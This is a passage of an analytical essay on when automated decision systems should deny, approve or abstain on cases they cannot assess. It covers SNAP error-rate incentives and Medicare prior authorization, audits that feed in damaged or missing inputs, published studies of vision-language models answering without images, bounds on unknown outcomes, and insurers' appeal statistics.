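| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

This gives states a reason to avoid cases that are hard to assess. Suppose a state gives 1,000 households $300 each a month in benefits. It makes errors worth $18,000 on the 100 households with irregular earnings and $6,000 on the other 900. Its error rate is 24,000/300,000, or 8%, so it owes $30,000 a month. It then demands so much proof of income that 50 of the households with irregular earnings drop out, though all 50 may be eligible. Errors fall to $15,000 on $285,000 of benefits, a rate of 5.3%. Once the new rate applies, the state owes nothing.

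Under cost-sharing, a state also saves money directly each time it refuses a household. A state that pays 10% saves $30 a month by refusing a household $300, whereas previously the federal government kept the whole saving. The same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75% in October 2026, so a $100 review now costs a state $75 instead of $50.

States can also respond by making fewer mistakes, as the law intends. It is too early to know which response will dominate, but earlier experience suggests a mixture. *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* (Kabbani and Wilde, 2003) examines states that made households prove their eligibility more often during the 1990s. Error rates fell, but so did participation, particularly among working families.

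### When each default is justified

The fact that operators profit from denials does not make denial the wrong default. The earlier test for suspending Child Benefit before an enquiry applies to defaults too. Let q be the probability that an unassessed case meets the standard, A the harm of a wrong approval that nobody can later undo, and D the harm of a wrongful denial up to the point when someone corrects it. Denying by default does less harm on average when

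q < A/(A + D)

Denying by default is easiest to defend when a wrong approval would do serious harm and a denial causes only a short delay. Suppose the software that checks prescriptions for dangerous allergies goes down for an hour. Suppose also that one prescription in 1,000 would cause a severe reaction, and that such a reaction is 100,000 times as harmful as an hour's wait. Dispensing 1,000 prescriptions unchecked would then do about 100 times as much harm as holding them for the hour. The pharmacy should hold them, even though 999 of the patients would have been safe. It would need an exception for a patient who is having an asthma attack and needs an inhaler, because for that patient the wait may be more harmful than the risk of a reaction.

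CMS makes a version of this argument for WISeR. The programme excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay, and a doctor can correct a refusal by resubmitting. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how long the correction takes. Suppose a wrong approval wastes $4,000 and each day of pain counts as a $50 loss. With a three-day delay, D is $150 and denial is the better default if q is below 96%. With a six-week delay, D is $2,100 and the limit falls to 66%. If 84% of unassessed requests deserve approval, the share approved after physicians' reviews in Texas, denying by default is justified at CMS's target speed but not with a six-week wait. The value of a day's pain is invented, and unassessed requests may be weaker than average, but the example shows that the delay can determine whether denial is the right default.

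q is fixed in the formula, but people may respond to the default. If a supplier of skin substitutes knew that Medicare approved every unreadable request, it could send unreadable ones on purpose. The risk is much smaller when applicants can neither cause nor predict the failure.

Denial by default is justified if a wrong approval would do serious, irreversible harm, or if people could exploit automatic approval. The operator must also be able to correct a wrongful denial before it does much damage, and the person denied must know how to get it corrected. Approval by default is justified if delay would do serious or lasting harm and the operator can afford the wrong approvals or recover the money later, provided applicants cannot easily make the assessment fail. Both defaults may be unacceptable, for example when a patient urgently needs a treatment that is dangerous for some people, and the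 operator then needs a person on call to decide.

An operator can also put a time limit on the closed default. Suppose Medicare held each unassessed WISeR request for three days and then approved it unless a vendor had decided otherwise, with an exception for treatments prone to fraud. If vendors decided 90% of these requests correctly in that time, the average harm on the figures above would be about $190 per request, compared with $640 for immediate approval and $1,764 for a six-week hold followed by a correct decision. A vendor that missed the deadline would also lose its chance of a payment, so it would have a reason to answer on time.

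## Testing whether a system keeps the two outcomes apart

A deadline or a safer default can help an unassessed case only if the system reports it as unassessed. An auditor can check this by submitting inputs that nobody could assess and recording what the system does with them. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely include such inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a test of abstention is useful only if its data include the kinds of cases where the system should abstain.

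### An audit with unassessable inputs

Suppose an auditor takes 100 complete loan applications from people who qualify and makes several damaged copies of each. If the system approves a complete application but denies a damaged copy, the damage caused the denial. The auditor also adds 100 applications from bankrupt people, which the lender can properly refuse even though the income page has been removed.

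| 100 applications of each kind | Approved | Denied | Abstained | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94 | 2 | 4 | Approve |
| Blank form | 0 | 100 | 0 | Abstain |
| Corrupted file | 0 | 0 | 100 | Abstain |
| Cut off before the income page | 31 | 52 | 17 | Abstain |
| Documents in an unsupported language | 5 | 88 | 7 | Abstain |
| Business loan, outside the model's scope | 40 | 45 | 15 | Abstain |
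| Another person's payslips | 72 | 22 | 6 | Abstain |
| Income page removed | 12 | 70 | 18 | Abstain |
| Income page removed, applicant bankrupt | 0 | 97 | 3 | Deny |

The system handles corrupted files correctly, probably because the program that opens them returns an error. It denies every blank form. Removing the income page raises denials from 2 to 70, so the system treats missing income as low income. It also approves 72 applications that contain someone else's payslips. An auditor who counted only denials would miss this error.

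The complete applications and the bankrupt applicants test whether a system abstains too readily. A system that always abstained would get every other row right.

The auditor should send the test cases through the whole pipeline and read both the stored record and the letter. If the model abstains but the database stores a zero, the lender still fails the test. The auditor also needs enough cases, because even with no denials among 100 corrupted files, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true denial rate is below about 3%.

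If the operator can adjust the confidence threshold, the auditor should also run the same cases at several settings. A system that declines a case at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%. One of the language models that Moon tested made inconsistent decisions of this kind on up to 40% of questions.

### Why one kind of bad input is not enough

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this audit on models that answer questions about images. They asked each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The table shows how often versions of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered when the image was blank or wrong, and how often they declined when it was right.

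| Version of the model | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Wrongly declined a good image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained with good and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained with all four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

A test with only blank images would give the second version a perfect score, even though it answered more than nine in ten questions when given the wrong image. The third version is much safer on bad images but declines to answer on more than a fifth of the good ones. A language model produced these counts, and checks against human labels suggest that it overcounted failures on bad images.

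Other tests also gave very different results depending on how researchers removed the evidence. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) offered seven open models an "unknown" option on yes-or-no questions. With no image, six of them practically never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. But when the researchers added heavy noise to the image, two of those six chose "unknown" about 80% of the time. A test with only noisy images would have made those two models look cautious.

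The type of question can matter as much as the type of damage. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested four models on 1,300 questions about scenes without supplying the images. Three models never declined to answer. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, declined 593 of 600 questions about consistency and spatial layout but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. A lender should therefore test each kind of loan and each field the model reads, because good behaviour on one may not carry over to another.

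The auditor should also test the system with the instructions it uses in practice. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that had not been attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of a kind common in model testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or said that it could not make a diagnosis. A failed photo upload could therefore lead to a false alarm about cancer.

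Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six standard tests after the researchers removed the images, because they could infer many answers from the wording of the questions. An auditor can test any system the same way, by removing the evidence and comparing the results. If the mix of approvals and denials barely changes, the system was probably not relying on that evidence.

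It is harder to detect that one item is missing than that everything is. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object, then asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models were right on 94–100% of the original photographs but noticed the absence in only 40–70% of the edited ones. The right answer for the edited photographs was "not visible", which is a finding, not an abstention. But a model that fills in a missing part of a photograph may also fill in a missing figure on a form.

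Luo also found that one model's internal state distinguished edited from original photographs fairly well, but he could not tell whether it was responding to the missing part or to traces of the editing. An auditor can check whether a system is responding to such traces by using the same editing method to remove something irrelevant, such as a phone number. The system's decision should stay the same.

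### Numbers to publish together

An audit shows what a system does with known inputs. The operator also needs to publish figures for real cases, and any single figure can mislead. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 applications, and each would get 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. System A abstains on 200 applications, including 70 of its 100 potential errors. System B abstains on 500, including 95 of its 100.

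| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share answered) | 80% | 50% |
| Selective risk (error rate among answers) | 3.75% | 1% |
| Errors prevented | 70 | 95 |
| Right answers withheld | 130 | 405 |

System B looks better if the operator publishes only selective risk. Its error rate is low because it abstains on almost every hard case and many easy ones, which leaves 500 applications for someone else to decide.

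No single score can replace the separate figures. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a combined measure, the share of cases in which a system either answers correctly or abstains when it would have been wrong. System A scores 84% and System B 59%. But a system that never abstained would score 90%, because the measure penalises withholding a right answer as much as giving a wrong one. It would also penalise a system for abstaining on a blank form if a guess would have been right.

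| Figure | How it can look good alone | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The system denies every unreadable application | Selective risk, including those denials |
| Selective risk | The system abstains on every hard case | Coverage |
| Total abstentions | Fewer blurred uploads hide an increase in registry faults | Abstentions by cause |
| Overall abstention rate | Most abstentions fall on one group | Abstentions by group |
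| Average time to resolution | Only the easy cases have closed | Share still open after set periods |
| Share of abstentions resolved | The operator closes cases without assessing them | Final outcomes of abstained cases |

A system that returns a result for every case can be failing to recognise the cases it can't assess. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial in which the screening software could return grey for "insufficient image quality" but never did, although human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. The clinics would have seen an abstention rate of zero and might have concluded that their photographs were fine.

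Differences between groups can be large even when the overall rate is low. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the 8% of patients whom the US clearance trial of IDx-DR could not fully analyse. The published counts imply that this happened to 29% of patients whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, and to 5% of the others. It also happened to 13% of Black patients and 6% of white patients, although the researchers found no significant difference by race. These figures include patients whose human reference grading was incomplete, so not all of them are abstentions by the software.

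Average time to resolution can be misleading if it covers only closed cases, because it leaves out the slowest ones. Suppose a lender's system abstains on 100 applications. The lender resolves 60 of them in an average of five days, while the other 40 have been open for two months. The lender can truthfully report an average of five days, but a better report would include the 40% still open after two months.

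The lender should then state what happened in the 60 cases it resolved. If it approved 45, refused 10 and closed five without an assessment, most of the applicants on whom the model abstained were qualified, and denying them by default would have been a serious mistake. If it closed 55 because nobody replied, the lender still knows little about whether those people qualified, even though it resolved their cases quickly.

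### Bounds on unknown outcomes

Unresolved cases also limit what the lender can say about the whole batch. In the original example, 200 of the 900 assessed applications (22.2%) failed, but the true failure rate for all 1,000 was between 20% and 30%, depending on how many of the 100 unread applications would have failed.

In general, if N is the total number of cases, f the number that failed and u the number without an assessment, then

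f/N ≤ true failure rate ≤ (f + u)/N

The gap between the two limits is u/N, which equals 1 minus coverage. Receiving more applications does not narrow it. A lender that received a million applications and left 10% unread would still have a gap of 10 percentage points.

The 22.2% figure describes the whole batch only if the unread applications would fail as often as the others. The bounds require no assumption about the unread applications, but they assume the system judged the other 900 correctly. If it misjudged 45 of them (5%), the range widens to 15.5%–34.5%.

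The lender can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the unread applications. Suppose it picks 30 of the 100, obtains readable documents for all of them, and finds that 12 fail. It now knows that at least 212 applications fail and at least 718 pass, so the true rate must be between 21.2% and 28.2%.

Because the sample was random, the lender can also use it to estimate the rest. At a failure rate of 40%, about 40 of the 100 would fail, bringing the total to 240, or 24%. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% range is roughly 22.5% to 25.5%. Investigating 30 applications has narrowed the range from 10 points to about three. The unread applications also appear weaker than the rest, so 22.2% is probably too low.

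This works only if the lender resolves every sampled case. If 10 of the 30 fail, 14 pass and six applicants never reply, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 33% to 53%. Counting the six as failures, as HMRC did with unanswered letters in its pilot, would mean assuming the highest rate in that range. The lender should put extra effort into reaching these six, even if it could not do so for all 100.

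### Inconclusive results in diagnostic studies

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure a test's accuracy and some patients get no clear result. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, distinguish three situations. A missing result was never recorded. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that was done but produced nothing usable, perhaps because the image was poor. An intermediate result is valid but lies between clearly positive and clearly negative.

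Researchers often leave out patients with inconclusive results. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries did so. They also cite a review finding that only a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and what the researchers did with them. Dropping intermediate results tends to exaggerate accuracy because it removes borderline patients, who are hard to classify. Dropping uninterpretable results can do the same if the test fails more often in patients whose disease is hard to detect.

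*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with rows for positive, indeterminate and negative results and columns for patients with and without the disease. It also recommends a cautious calculation called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. The lower accuracy figures for the German retinal study come from this method.

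Among patients with a complete human grading in the IDx-DR trial, the software gave a result for 198 with disease and 621 without. It detected disease in 173 of the 198 and correctly reported no disease in 556 of the 621. Another 33 patients received "insufficient image quality" instead of a result, and 10 of them had disease.

| Treatment of the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
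| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Intention to diagnose | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| All referred to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| All sent home | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

Leaving out the 33 patients raises sensitivity by about four percentage points compared with counting them as errors. The effect is small because few patients ended up without a result. In the German study, where a third of patients had no result, the same choice made a difference of more than 37 percentage points.

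The "sent home" and "referred" rows show what would happen to patients under two real policies. Intention to diagnose is useful as a worst case, but it does not describe a real policy, because no clinic would send home everyone with disease and refer everyone without it. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that intention to diagnose can substantially bias estimates of the test's own accuracy.

Some evidence supports that warning. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans with a statistical model that accounts for patients who had no usable scan. The model's estimates were close to those obtained by leaving these patients out, while intention to diagnose gave lower estimates. Leaving patients out is reasonable if their scans failed for reasons unrelated to the disease. That is doubtful here, because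 calcium deposits in the arteries can spoil a scan and are more common in people with heart disease. Readers can do the calculation themselves if a study publishes the full three-row table.

Sometimes the reference standard fails instead. In the IDx-DR trial, another 40 patients lacked a complete human grading, so nobody knew whether the software was right about them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming it was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%. That sensitivity is below the trial's 85% target, although the researchers report that it would still have been high enough to rule out the level they had defined as inferior.

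### Appeals as evidence

Outside a medical trial, an operator rarely has an independent check on every decision, so appeals are often the only public evidence of wrongful denials. US health insurers recently had to publish appeal figures for prior authorization, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed the largest insurers' figures for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The overturn rate was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

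The two-thirds overturn rate for appealed Medicare Advantage denials can't be applied to all denials, because few people appeal and, like the Texas districts that requested rescoring, they tend to choose strong cases. Suppose that people appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 67. Nobody has re-examined the other 900, so the share of all 1,000 that an appeal would overturn could be anywhere from 6.7% to 96.7%.

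The 67 successful appeals are also hard to interpret. KFF notes that a high overturn rate could mean insurers should have approved the requests at the start, or that the requests lacked the necessary documents. Suppose 45 of the 67 succeeded after the doctor sent a missing scan, and 22 succeeded on the original evidence. The 22 were faulty negative judgments, so the insurer should look at its criteria or its reviewers. The 45 may have been cases the insurer could not assess and should have returned with a request for the scan. The published percentage combines the two groups.

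Insurers' prior authorization figures do not let readers separate inability to assess from negative judgment. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) points out that insurers need not report why they denied a request, so readers cannot judge whether the denial was appropriate. Insurers also combine all treatments except prescription drugs in one figure.

Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, received more incomplete requests or judged appeals more generously. The rules could also explain part of the gap between Medicare Advantage and the other programmes. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This gives the plan a reason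 to examine the appeal carefully, so a high overturn rate can partly be a sign that appeals work.

The rules require insurers to report percentages but not counts, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have upheld them all or received no appeals. Missing counts also make it harder to reconcile figures for the same company. In April, KFF found that UnitedHealthcare reported on its website that it approved 95% of Medicare Advantage requests. In August, KFF put the denial rate for standard requests at UnitedHealthcare's parent company at 17%. The figures may differ because they cover different requests or weight plans differently, but readers cannot check this.

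The data on response times are also incomplete. The median was about one day for standard requests in all three markets, but the median can be one day even if some patients waited three weeks, and insurers do not have to publish the share of requests that took longer than the legal limit.

In July 2026, CMS told insurers that it expects them to publish counts but did not require it. A proposed rule would require counts and the number of requests that remain denied after an appeal, but not a breakdown by type of treatment.

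An insurer could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Suppose it reviews 200 of the 900 and finds that 30 (15%) were wrong. That implies about 135 wrongful denials in the whole group. Adding the 67 successful appeals brings the total to about 202 of the original 1,000, or 20%. The reviewers would have to request any missing documents before deciding, because otherwise they would uphold most of the denials caused by missing paperwork.
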